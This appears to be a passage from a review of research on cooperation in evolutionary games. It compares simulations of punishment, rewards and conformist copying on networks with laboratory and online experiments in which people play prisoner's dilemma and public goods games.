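Punishment helps cooperation only if players who match their neighbours lose less from it. *Effects of punishment in a mobile population playing the prisoner's dilemma game* (Amor and Fort, 2011) simulated 1,000 players who moved around a plane and played the weak prisoner's dilemma with whoever was near, at b = 1.1. Each punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the punished player's by 3. Everyone ended up defecting without punishment, but cooperating when cooperators punished 10 per cent of the defectors they met. Cooperation still won when all other kinds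 of punishment, including cooperators punishing each other, followed 5 per cent of encounters, but not when they followed 10 per cent.

At 10 per cent, a player expects to lose 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4 in every encounter, whether or not the two strategies match, so the fines no longer favour either strategy. At 5 per cent, players with the same strategy expect to lose 0.2 each, while in a mixed pair the cooperator expects to lose 0.25 and the defector 0.35. Players in this model cannot drop the habit of punishing, so the result does not show that the habit would last.

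Rewards avoid second-order free riding if those who give them also profit from them. In *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2015), cooperators can pay into a fund that rewards only contributing cooperators, and defectors can run an identical fund for themselves. Both funds return more than their members put in, so players who stay out disappear. On a lattice, raising the return lowered the r that cooperators needed, and at r = 3.5 it was enough to turn full defection into full cooperation. Without a network, defectors won from an even start at any r below the group size of five, but cooperators could win if they began as the majority. The mutual fine has the same two properties.

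### Copying rules that players can change

Players may also stop conforming if they notice that others earn more. In Szolnoki and Chen's model, players can copy a neighbour's way of learning as well as its strategy. Half start as conformists and half as payoff-driven learners. Even a conformist changes its way of learning by comparing payoffs under the Fermi rule, so conformity can spread only where conformists earn more.

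Szolnoki and Perc found that fixed conformists help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but this benefit largely disappears when players can choose how to learn. At b = 1.5, cooperators died out quickly even when they earned slightly more than nothing from defectors, a payoff close to that of the weak game. Defectors earn most in the first rounds, and conformists who see mostly defectors join them. This leaves few large clusters of conforming cooperators whose earnings could attract others. Also, only half the players conform at the start, whereas fixed conformists supported cooperation at high temptations only when they were a large majority.

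Conformity did better in the snowdrift game, where cooperating with a defector still earns something. Szolnoki and Chen started one simulation with a separate block for each combination of strategy and learning method, with b = 1.4 and a payoff of 0.4 for a cooperator who meets a defector. Payoff-driven cooperators and defectors mixed, while conforming cooperators formed solid clusters in which everyone earned the full reward. Payoff-driven players next to these clusters switched to conformity, and eventually everyone was a conforming cooperator. Conforming defectors in a solid cluster of their own earn nothing, so other players have no reason to imitate them.

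The choice of learning method favours conformists who cooperate, which removes the even odds between cooperation and defection in a population of only conformists. Conformity loses again when the temptation to defect or the payoff from cooperating with a defector is high. Once these two payoffs add up to more than 2, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. Mixed groups of payoff-driven players can then compete with the solid clusters, and they take over when the payoffs are high enough.

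Payoff-driven and conformist learning can also work together to help cooperation spread. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is best for each player, but a player who cooperates alone makes a loss. Szolnoki and Chen placed payoff-driven players on one half of a lattice and conformists on the other, with b = 0.89 and a loss of 0.3 for a lone cooperator. Defectors were winning on both sides until a mixture of conformist and payoff-driven cooperators formed and spread over the whole lattice. The conformist cooperators did not copy richer defectors, and the payoff-driven cooperators roughened the smooth borders that conformist defectors need to advance. With payoff-driven copying alone, defectors would have won at these payoffs.

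Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, studied the related question of whom people imitate. Players belong to several groups, play the public goods game in each, and copy both the strategy and the copying rule of the person they imitate. Under individual-based copying, a player picks one of its groups at random and favours high earners within it. Under group-based copying, a player favours groups with high average earnings and copies a random member of the one it picks. Under a third rule, a player favours high-earning groups and then high earners within the chosen group.

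None of these players follows a rule of copying the majority, but a random member of a group most likely uses the group's more common strategy, so group-based copying resembles voter-model copying inside a group selected by payoff. Defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, but groups with more cooperators earn more on average, so this rule favours cooperation.

Wang and colleagues calculated how large r must be for cooperators to make up more than half the population on average, when payoffs influence copying only weakly and players sometimes switch at random. In a large population where each player belongs to m groups of g players, the thresholds are

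$$r_{\text{individual}} = g, \qquad r_{\text{group}} = \frac{gm}{m+g-1}.$$

When all three rules compete, the threshold lies between these values and equals that of the rule that favours success at both steps. With two groups of four per player, the figures are:

| Copying rule | r needed for cooperators to exceed one half |
|---|---|
| Individual-based | 4 |
| Success at both steps | 3.08 |
| All three rules competing | 3.08 |
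| Group-based | 1.6 |

Most of the benefit of group-based copying disappears once players can choose other rules. The rule survives because cooperators who use it are less likely to switch to defection. It was the most common rule among cooperators in all 24 real networks that Wang and colleagues examined, although the differences were small. In a network of history co-authors, cooperators using group-based copying made up 15.1 per cent of the population, compared with 12.8 and 12.7 per cent for cooperators using the other two rules. Cooperators were therefore only about 41 per cent of the population, less than the 50 per cent that random switching alone would give.

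### Which results depend on compulsion

Forcing players to punish matters most in unstructured populations, where the mutual fine makes full cooperation stable only if nobody can stop fining. Once everyone cooperates, being willing to fine no longer lowers a player's payoff, so players who would not fine anyone can become common by chance, and defectors can then spread. Rand and Nowak's averages suggest that freely chosen punishment does not increase cooperation in such populations when players can punish anyone.

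On lattices, cooperators keep punishing by choice if the fine is large enough relative to the cost of imposing it and the population is large enough for a few punishers to survive the early rounds. Defectors usually stop punishing, which helps the cooperators. The general finding that fines promote cooperation on lattices therefore does not depend on forcing players to punish, although the exact thresholds do.

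The benefit of conformists in the prisoner's dilemma depends much more on forcing players to conform, because it requires a large majority who keep conforming without comparing payoffs. Conformity can spread by itself in the snowdrift game and helps cooperators in the stag hunt, but cooperation is easier in both games than in the prisoner's dilemma.

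## Experiments with people

Most simulations in which a network, a fine or a group of conformists helps cooperation assume that at least some players tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Experimenters can test this assumption by paying people to play the same games on the same networks and recording their choices.

### Whether people copy those who earn more

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues recruited 400 biology students at three German universities and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. In each round, players made one choice that applied to all four games,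 then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same. In the other ten, the computer moved everyone to a random position before each round.

Cooperation began at about 70 per cent and declined in both versions, with no significant difference between them. The clusters that spatial reciprocity depends on rarely formed. Only 45 of the 5,760 decisions in the fixed groups came from a cooperator whose four neighbours were all cooperating.

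This seems to be because people often switch strategies for no visible reason. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected in the next round 28 per cent of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25 per cent of the time. In Helbing and colleagues' punishment game, random switching by about one player in a hundred was enough to break up the clusters.

At the start, 38 per cent of choices differed from those of a player who always copies the best earner in the neighbourhood. By the last round, the fitted figure was about 15 per cent. A random choice matches that rule half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues doubled these figures and simulated players who chose at random 76 per cent of the time at first and 30 per cent at the end, and otherwise copied the best earner. The simulation reproduced the decline in cooperation, which was almost the same with fixed and random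 neighbours.

Players still switched more often when a neighbour with the other strategy had earned much more than they had, and the Fermi rule fitted this roughly. If the fit uses payoffs in euros, the noise K is about €0.83, nearly three times the reward for mutual cooperation. Many simulations of social pressure set K at a tenth of that reward, so people in this experiment followed earnings far more loosely than simulated players do. Defectors also switched less readily than cooperators.

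*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* pooled data from three lattice experiments and found no significant evidence that people copy the best earner or compare payoffs with a neighbour. All three data sets instead supported moody conditional cooperation, in which people are more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated in the previous round, but mainly if they cooperated in that round themselves.

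Players in all these experiments could see their neighbours' earnings. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested what people do without that information. They ran nine sessions of 50 rounds with 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, on the same kind of 4 × 4 lattice. Players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings in five sessions and only the choices in the other four.

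Cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten rounds whether earnings were hidden or visible. The distributions of cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the two versions, but individual choices differed. In a regression, a player who had earned the same as the neighbours switched strategy 29 per cent of the time in either version. When the neighbours had earned ten points more, the player switched about 35 per cent of the time if earnings were hidden and 44 per cent if they were visible. Most of the extra switching was towards defection, because defectors usually earned more.

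This is the best evidence that people imitate success at all, but it is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Grujić and Lenaerts treated each of the 7,200 decisions as a separate data point, although they came from 144 people in nine groups whose members reacted to one another. They also note that a large payoff gap may provoke an emotional response rather than a decision to imitate. The evidence therefore supports a modest tendency to compare payoffs, but random choice and habit explain more of what people do.

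### What happens to networks when payoffs are ignored

If people mostly ignore what their neighbours earn, it matters how much of the theory depends on people responding to those earnings. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated seven ways of updating strategies on six population structures: a lattice, a random network, a scale-free network, a population whose links changed every round, and two real networks, one of e-mail contacts at a Spanish university and one of users of an encryption program. Each player had a probability of cooperating, which started anywhere between 0 and 1 and could change every ten rounds.

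Four of the rules, including the Fermi rule and copying the best earner, had players copy neighbours according to their earnings. The final level of cooperation under these rules depended heavily on the network. For example, in the weak prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 1.5, the Fermi rule with little noise raised cooperation above its starting level on scale-free networks.

The other three rules took no account of neighbours' earnings, and the shape of the network stopped mattering:

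| Rule | What a player does | Result on all six structures |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | Copies a random neighbour | Cooperation stays on average at its starting level, about one half |
| Best response | Shifts towards whatever would have paid more against the neighbours' last choices | Full defection, or a slow decline in the weak game |
| Reinforcement learning | Repeats choices that paid at least as much as it hoped for, and avoids the others | Cooperation settles at 30–40 per cent when hopes lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation |

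The last result is close to what experimenters see. A player who learns only from its own payoffs ignores what its neighbours do or earn, so their arrangement makes no difference. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* describes a learning model in which players judge their payoffs against an aspiration level. The model reproduces how people respond to cooperating neighbours, and its results are also insensitive to the network.

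Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, built the behaviour observed in experiments into a model. With a mix of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators, the model gives the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in an unstructured population.

Cimini and Sánchez conclude that theorists should stop using rules based on payoff comparison to model people. Grujić and Lenaerts' later evidence does not support going that far, but the simulations suggest that the effect of social pressure depends on payoff comparison. Majority copying was not among the seven rules they simulated. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, it helps cooperators only because payoff-driven players move the borders that conformists straighten, so conformists have no advantage to amplify if nobody compares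 payoffs.

### Whether the shape of the network matters

*Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the largest test, in which 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, played online at the same time in December 2011. The computer placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each and the other 604 on a scale-free network with between 2 and 16 links each. They played a weak prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of about 1.43, first for 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then for 59 rounds with neighbours who changed every round.

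Cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to 40 per cent within a few rounds, then slowly settled at around 30 per cent. The curves and the distributions of individual cooperation were nearly identical for the two networks. Well-connected pupils did not cooperate clearly more or less than others, though there were too few of them to be sure. The largest payoff difference a pupil saw in their neighbourhood did not predict their next choice.

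This is strong evidence against a general benefit from hubs among people, but it does not quite test the hub mechanism in the simulations. Simulated hubs lead because their earnings add up over many links and far exceed everyone else's. In Aragón, the screen showed earnings per link so that pupils could not work out how many contacts their neighbours had. Simulated scale-free networks also lose most of their advantage when payoffs are averaged like this. Showing total earnings would make the test fairer, although pupils who ignored earnings per link might well ignore totals too.

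Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. In their games, a cooperator pays a cost for each neighbour to give that neighbour a benefit. Evolutionary theory for players who copy successful neighbours predicts that a fixed network favours cooperation only if the benefit divided by the cost is greater than the number of neighbours. In that case, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour gets back more than it spends on all its neighbours.

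In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on rings, each with two neighbours. The benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high and showed no significant decline when positions were fixed, but it fell when the computer reshuffled positions every round. In the second half of the session, the fixed groups cooperated significantly more than the reshuffled ones.

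They then recruited 1,163 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play games of 15 rounds. They combined two, four or six neighbours with benefits of two, four or six times the cost, and ran four sessions of each of the nine combinations. In the three combinations where the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, cooperation levelled off in the second half and cooperators clustered. In the other six, cooperation kept falling. When the ratio equalled the number of neighbours, cooperation in the final round was similar to that in games where the ratio was below it. Three further sets of sessions used the three favourable combinations but reshuffled the neighbours, and cooperation declined in those too.

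People also experimented less where cooperation did well. Among cooperators with only cooperating neighbours, 5.1 per cent defected in the next round when the ratio was high enough, compared with 14.1 per cent when it was not. Traulsen and colleagues' 28 per cent may therefore reflect a game that gave people little reason to keep cooperating rather than a fixed human rate of random choice.

Later results do not fit the rule well. Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, also used rings with two neighbours. Their median player cooperated in 38 per cent of rounds on a fixed ring and 4 per cent with reshuffled neighbours. This happened even though their game does not meet Rand and colleagues' condition. Choosing to cooperate costs a player 2 and gives the other player 4 more than defecting would, so the benefit-to-cost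 ratio is 2, equal to the number of neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs that do meet the condition and expected 45–60 per cent cooperation, but observed 30–40 per cent, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

The table uses the general version of the ratio, which Rand and colleagues give for any prisoner's dilemma. The Madrid experiment was a 2009 session with 169 engineering students, and *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* describes its design.

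| Experiment | Benefit divided by cost | Neighbours | Should a fixed network help? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No | No difference from reshuffling |
| Madrid lattice | 5.67 | 8 | No | No difference from reshuffling |
| Aragón lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | Fell to about 30 per cent |
| Aragón scale-free network | 5.67 | 3.1 on average | Yes | Fell to about 30 per cent |
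| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 6 | 2 | Yes | Stable, above reshuffling |
| Li and colleagues | 2 | 2 | No, exactly at the limit | Far above reshuffling |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 5 | 4 | Yes | 30–40 per cent, no reshuffled comparison |

Rand and colleagues point out that the Aragón experiment ran each network only once, and suggest that school pupils may experiment more than older players. Experimentation raises the ratio required. With random defections at 5.1 per cent, the theoretical requirement is 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four. Grujić and Lenaerts' ratio of 5 is barely above 4.99, so slightly more experimentation would explain their result. But people experiment less where cooperation is going well, so nobody can calculate the requirement before running the study.

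The number of neighbours is a better guide to the outcomes than the rule. Fixed networks helped cooperation most clearly when people had two neighbours. With more neighbours, they have helped only in Rand and colleagues' online games, which had four neighbours and a sixfold benefit. This is what one would expect if people were reciprocating, because a player with one or two partners can answer a defection without hurting many others, and the partner can tell why. Grujić, Eke and Cabrales ran repeated dilemmas with groups of two to five people and found that pairs behaved differently from larger groups. Cooperation in pairs fell at first, then rose above 80 per cent. Rand and colleagues reply that repetition alone is not enough, because cooperation still declined in their unfavourable treatments, which also had fixed partners. Repetition may still be enough when partners are few and the benefit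 is large, in which case cooperation would not depend on people copying successful neighbours.

### Punishing neighbours

Li and colleagues also tested whether punishment adds to the effect of a fixed network. They had 225 undergraduates at two Chinese universities play 50 rounds. Some could only cooperate or defect, while others could also punish, which cost the player 1 and took 4 from the other player.

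| Median result | Reshuffled neighbours | Fixed ring | Fixed ring with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which players cooperated | 4% | 38% | 37% |
| Rounds in which players punished | – | – | 7% |
| Payoff per round | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.58 |

Punishment did not raise cooperation, and it brought payoffs back to the level of players who met strangers every round. Players mostly used it in place of defection. With punishment, cooperators clustered less, and cooperation declined after the first ten rounds, whereas it rose slowly without punishment. With four neighbours, the median player cooperated in about 9 per cent of rounds with or without punishment.

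Li and colleagues suggest that people read a fine as an attack, and they cite earlier experiments in which pairs punished each other for several rounds without becoming more cooperative. In the models, a fined player earns less, so others are less likely to copy them. Fines won't promote cooperation in this way if they provoke anger or if few people copy high earners. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, found something similar in pairs where one player was stronger. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishment did not make them more likely to switch, and sometimes made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

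Unlike the punishing cooperators in Helbing and colleagues' simulations, who contribute and fine in the same round, Li's players had to choose between the two, so anyone who punished a defector stopped cooperating for that round. Each treatment also had only two sessions, and the significance tests compare individual players rather than sessions. The similarity between 38 and 37 per cent is therefore less precise than it looks, though it still makes a large benefit unlikely.

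The strength of punishment may matter too. Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, analysed laboratory games as networks and found that cooperation spread from person to person in every version. It spread further and lasted longer when punishing cost little and had a large impact. In the snowdrift game experiments of Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, severe fines were not necessarily more effective than mild ones, even at the same cost to the punisher. Severe fines worked better only where people would hardly have cooperated otherwise. This gives some support to the simulations in which a moderate fine works best, although the loss of small clusters, which explains the result in the simulations, is unlikely to explain how people behave.

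The models of mutual and minority punishment also assume that defectors fine cooperators. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) showed that people do this, and that how often they do it varies by city. They had 1,120 participants in 16 cities play the same public goods game in groups of four, whose members could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some cities people fined almost only those who had contributed less than they had, but in others they also often fined people who had contributed as much or more. The more common this antisocial punishment was, the less the groups cooperated when punishment was available. It was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak.

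So neither of the usual assumptions, that only defectors pay fines or that both sides fine each other equally, holds everywhere. The network can also affect who gets punished. Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori (2018), in *Monitoring and punishment networks in a common-pool resource dilemma*, varied who could observe and punish whom among people drawing on a shared resource. Those who took the most were punished on every network, but antisocial punishment was higher on well-connected networks where links ran both ways. Groups in which everyone could observe and punish everyone else were the least efficient, because they punished more.

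Boyd and Richerson's calculation that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, including a harmful one, also has an experimental counterpart. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink and colleagues (2017) changed a public goods game so that each contribution reduced the earnings of both the contributor and the group. People should then contribute nothing, yet contributions rose when players could punish one another, which left the groups poorer. In a second experiment, most participants judged not contributing to be socially inappropriate, whether or not punishment was available. The participants seem to have carried over a norm from situations where contributing helps, and punishment enforced it. The calculation requires an explicit rule about punishing those who fail to punish, but real groups may not need one for a harmful custom to take hold, at least for the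 length of a session.

### Copying the majority or answering in kind

Players who cooperate more when their neighbours do could be conforming, or they could be conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do their share. Both behaviours produce the same broad pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence of conformity. Traulsen and colleagues found that people were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours had cooperated, even though defecting earns the most in that case, and took this as a sign that people copy what is common as well as what succeeds. But even then people cooperated less than half the time, and a player who copies the majority would have cooperated more often.

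The table compares the chance of cooperating in the next round for conformists in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations and for human players who could not see their neighbours' earnings. The figures for the human players come from Grujić and Lenaerts' regression.

| Cooperating neighbours, out of four | Simulated conformist | Person who cooperated last round | Person who defected last round |
|---|---|---|---|
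| 0 | 0% | 57% | 22% |
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 27% |
| 3 | 100% | 65% | 30% |
| 4 | 100% | 68% | 33% |

A person's four neighbours together change the probability that the person cooperates by 11 percentage points, while the person's own last choice changes it by 35. The regression assumes that neighbours have the same influence on people who have just cooperated and people who have just defected. The Aragón data suggest instead that people who have just defected respond little to cooperating neighbours or even exploit them.

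Mood may not account for all of the 35 points. Some people nearly always cooperate and others nearly always defect, so when their data are pooled, a person's last choice is a good predictor of the next even if nobody reacts to anything. In the Aragón analysis, moving each pupil's whole sequence of choices to a random place in the network removed the influence of neighbours but left the gap between those who had just cooperated and those who had just defected.

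Simulated conformists help cooperators by keeping borders straight, but people with the responses in the table would blur any border within a few rounds. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the strict majority rule used on lattices, but they provide much less evidence about weak conformity. Henrich and Boyd calculated that a weight of half a per cent on copying the majority could be enough to sustain punishment, and no experiment of this size could detect so slight a tendency.

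Comparing fixed with reshuffled groups helps a little in distinguishing conformity from reciprocity. When neighbours change every round, players will not meet most of last round's neighbours in the next one, so they have less reason to reciprocate, while a conformist would react as before. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* found no significant difference in how Traulsen's players updated in the two versions. This is consistent with conformity, but players may also have treated last round's neighbours as a sample of how cooperative the whole group was. A cleaner test would show people the choices of a group whose decisions cannot affect them. Any response to that group would have to be conformity, and the extra response to their own partners would be reciprocity.

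Researchers also disagree about whether cooperation is contagious. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* found no positive contagion in online games on fixed networks. An earlier analysis by Fowler and Christakis reported that cooperation spreads through up to three steps of contact. Its data came from groups that changed every round, so a "step" partly measured the link between a person's present and past behaviour. Bond's finding that cooperation spreads in every version of the game makes the question harder to settle. The stronger spread under harsh punishment could come from fear of a fine as easily as from imitation.

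### What an hour of play leaves out

Most of these sessions lasted 15 to 60 rounds and took an hour or less. In Yang and colleagues' simulations with a mutual fine, which ran for 30,000 steps, cooperators became rare before recovering. An experiment that stopped after 50 rounds would probably record the decline and miss any recovery. Longer sessions might not help, because people who switch strategies at random as often as Traulsen's players did would keep breaking up clusters of cooperators.

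Small lattices are another obstacle, because on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges a cluster two players wide already takes up half the width, leaving hardly any border to straighten. The Aragón lattice was large enough for clusters to form, but that experiment had no fines and no treatment designed to bring out conformity. These experiments have therefore tested the habits that the central prediction about social pressure requires, but not the prediction itself, which is that social pressure helps cooperators by smoothing the edges of their clusters.

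The payments were small. Rand and colleagues' online players earned $0.93 on average on top of a $3 fee, and the Yale students about $12 on top of $10. Rand and colleagues cite studies in which online players with roughly a tenth of the usual stakes behaved much like people in a laboratory, so small payments may not distort choices much within this range. Experiments with such small payments cannot show what people do when a fine threatens their livelihood, or when cooperating is expensive for years.

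The designs also remove most sources of social pressure. Players in Aragón and Brussels chose between two colours, so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence them, and they did not know who their neighbours were. This limits outside influences on their choices, but it rules out embarrassment, reputation and argument, which are the usual reasons people conform. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about models in which opinions spread separately from actions.

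Partners were usually assigned, too. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, let people change their links. Cooperation stayed high when people could do this often, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators, but it failed when they rarely could. Leaving a partner is a form of pressure that fixed lattices cannot represent, and it affected cooperation more reliably than fines did on Li's rings.

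Some researchers have begun to run such games outside the laboratory. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) recorded nearly 54,000 ratings and transfers from 496 people in four rural Colombian communities to see whether people treat one another according to social standing. Unlike anonymous students, these participants have to go on living with the people they reward or punish.
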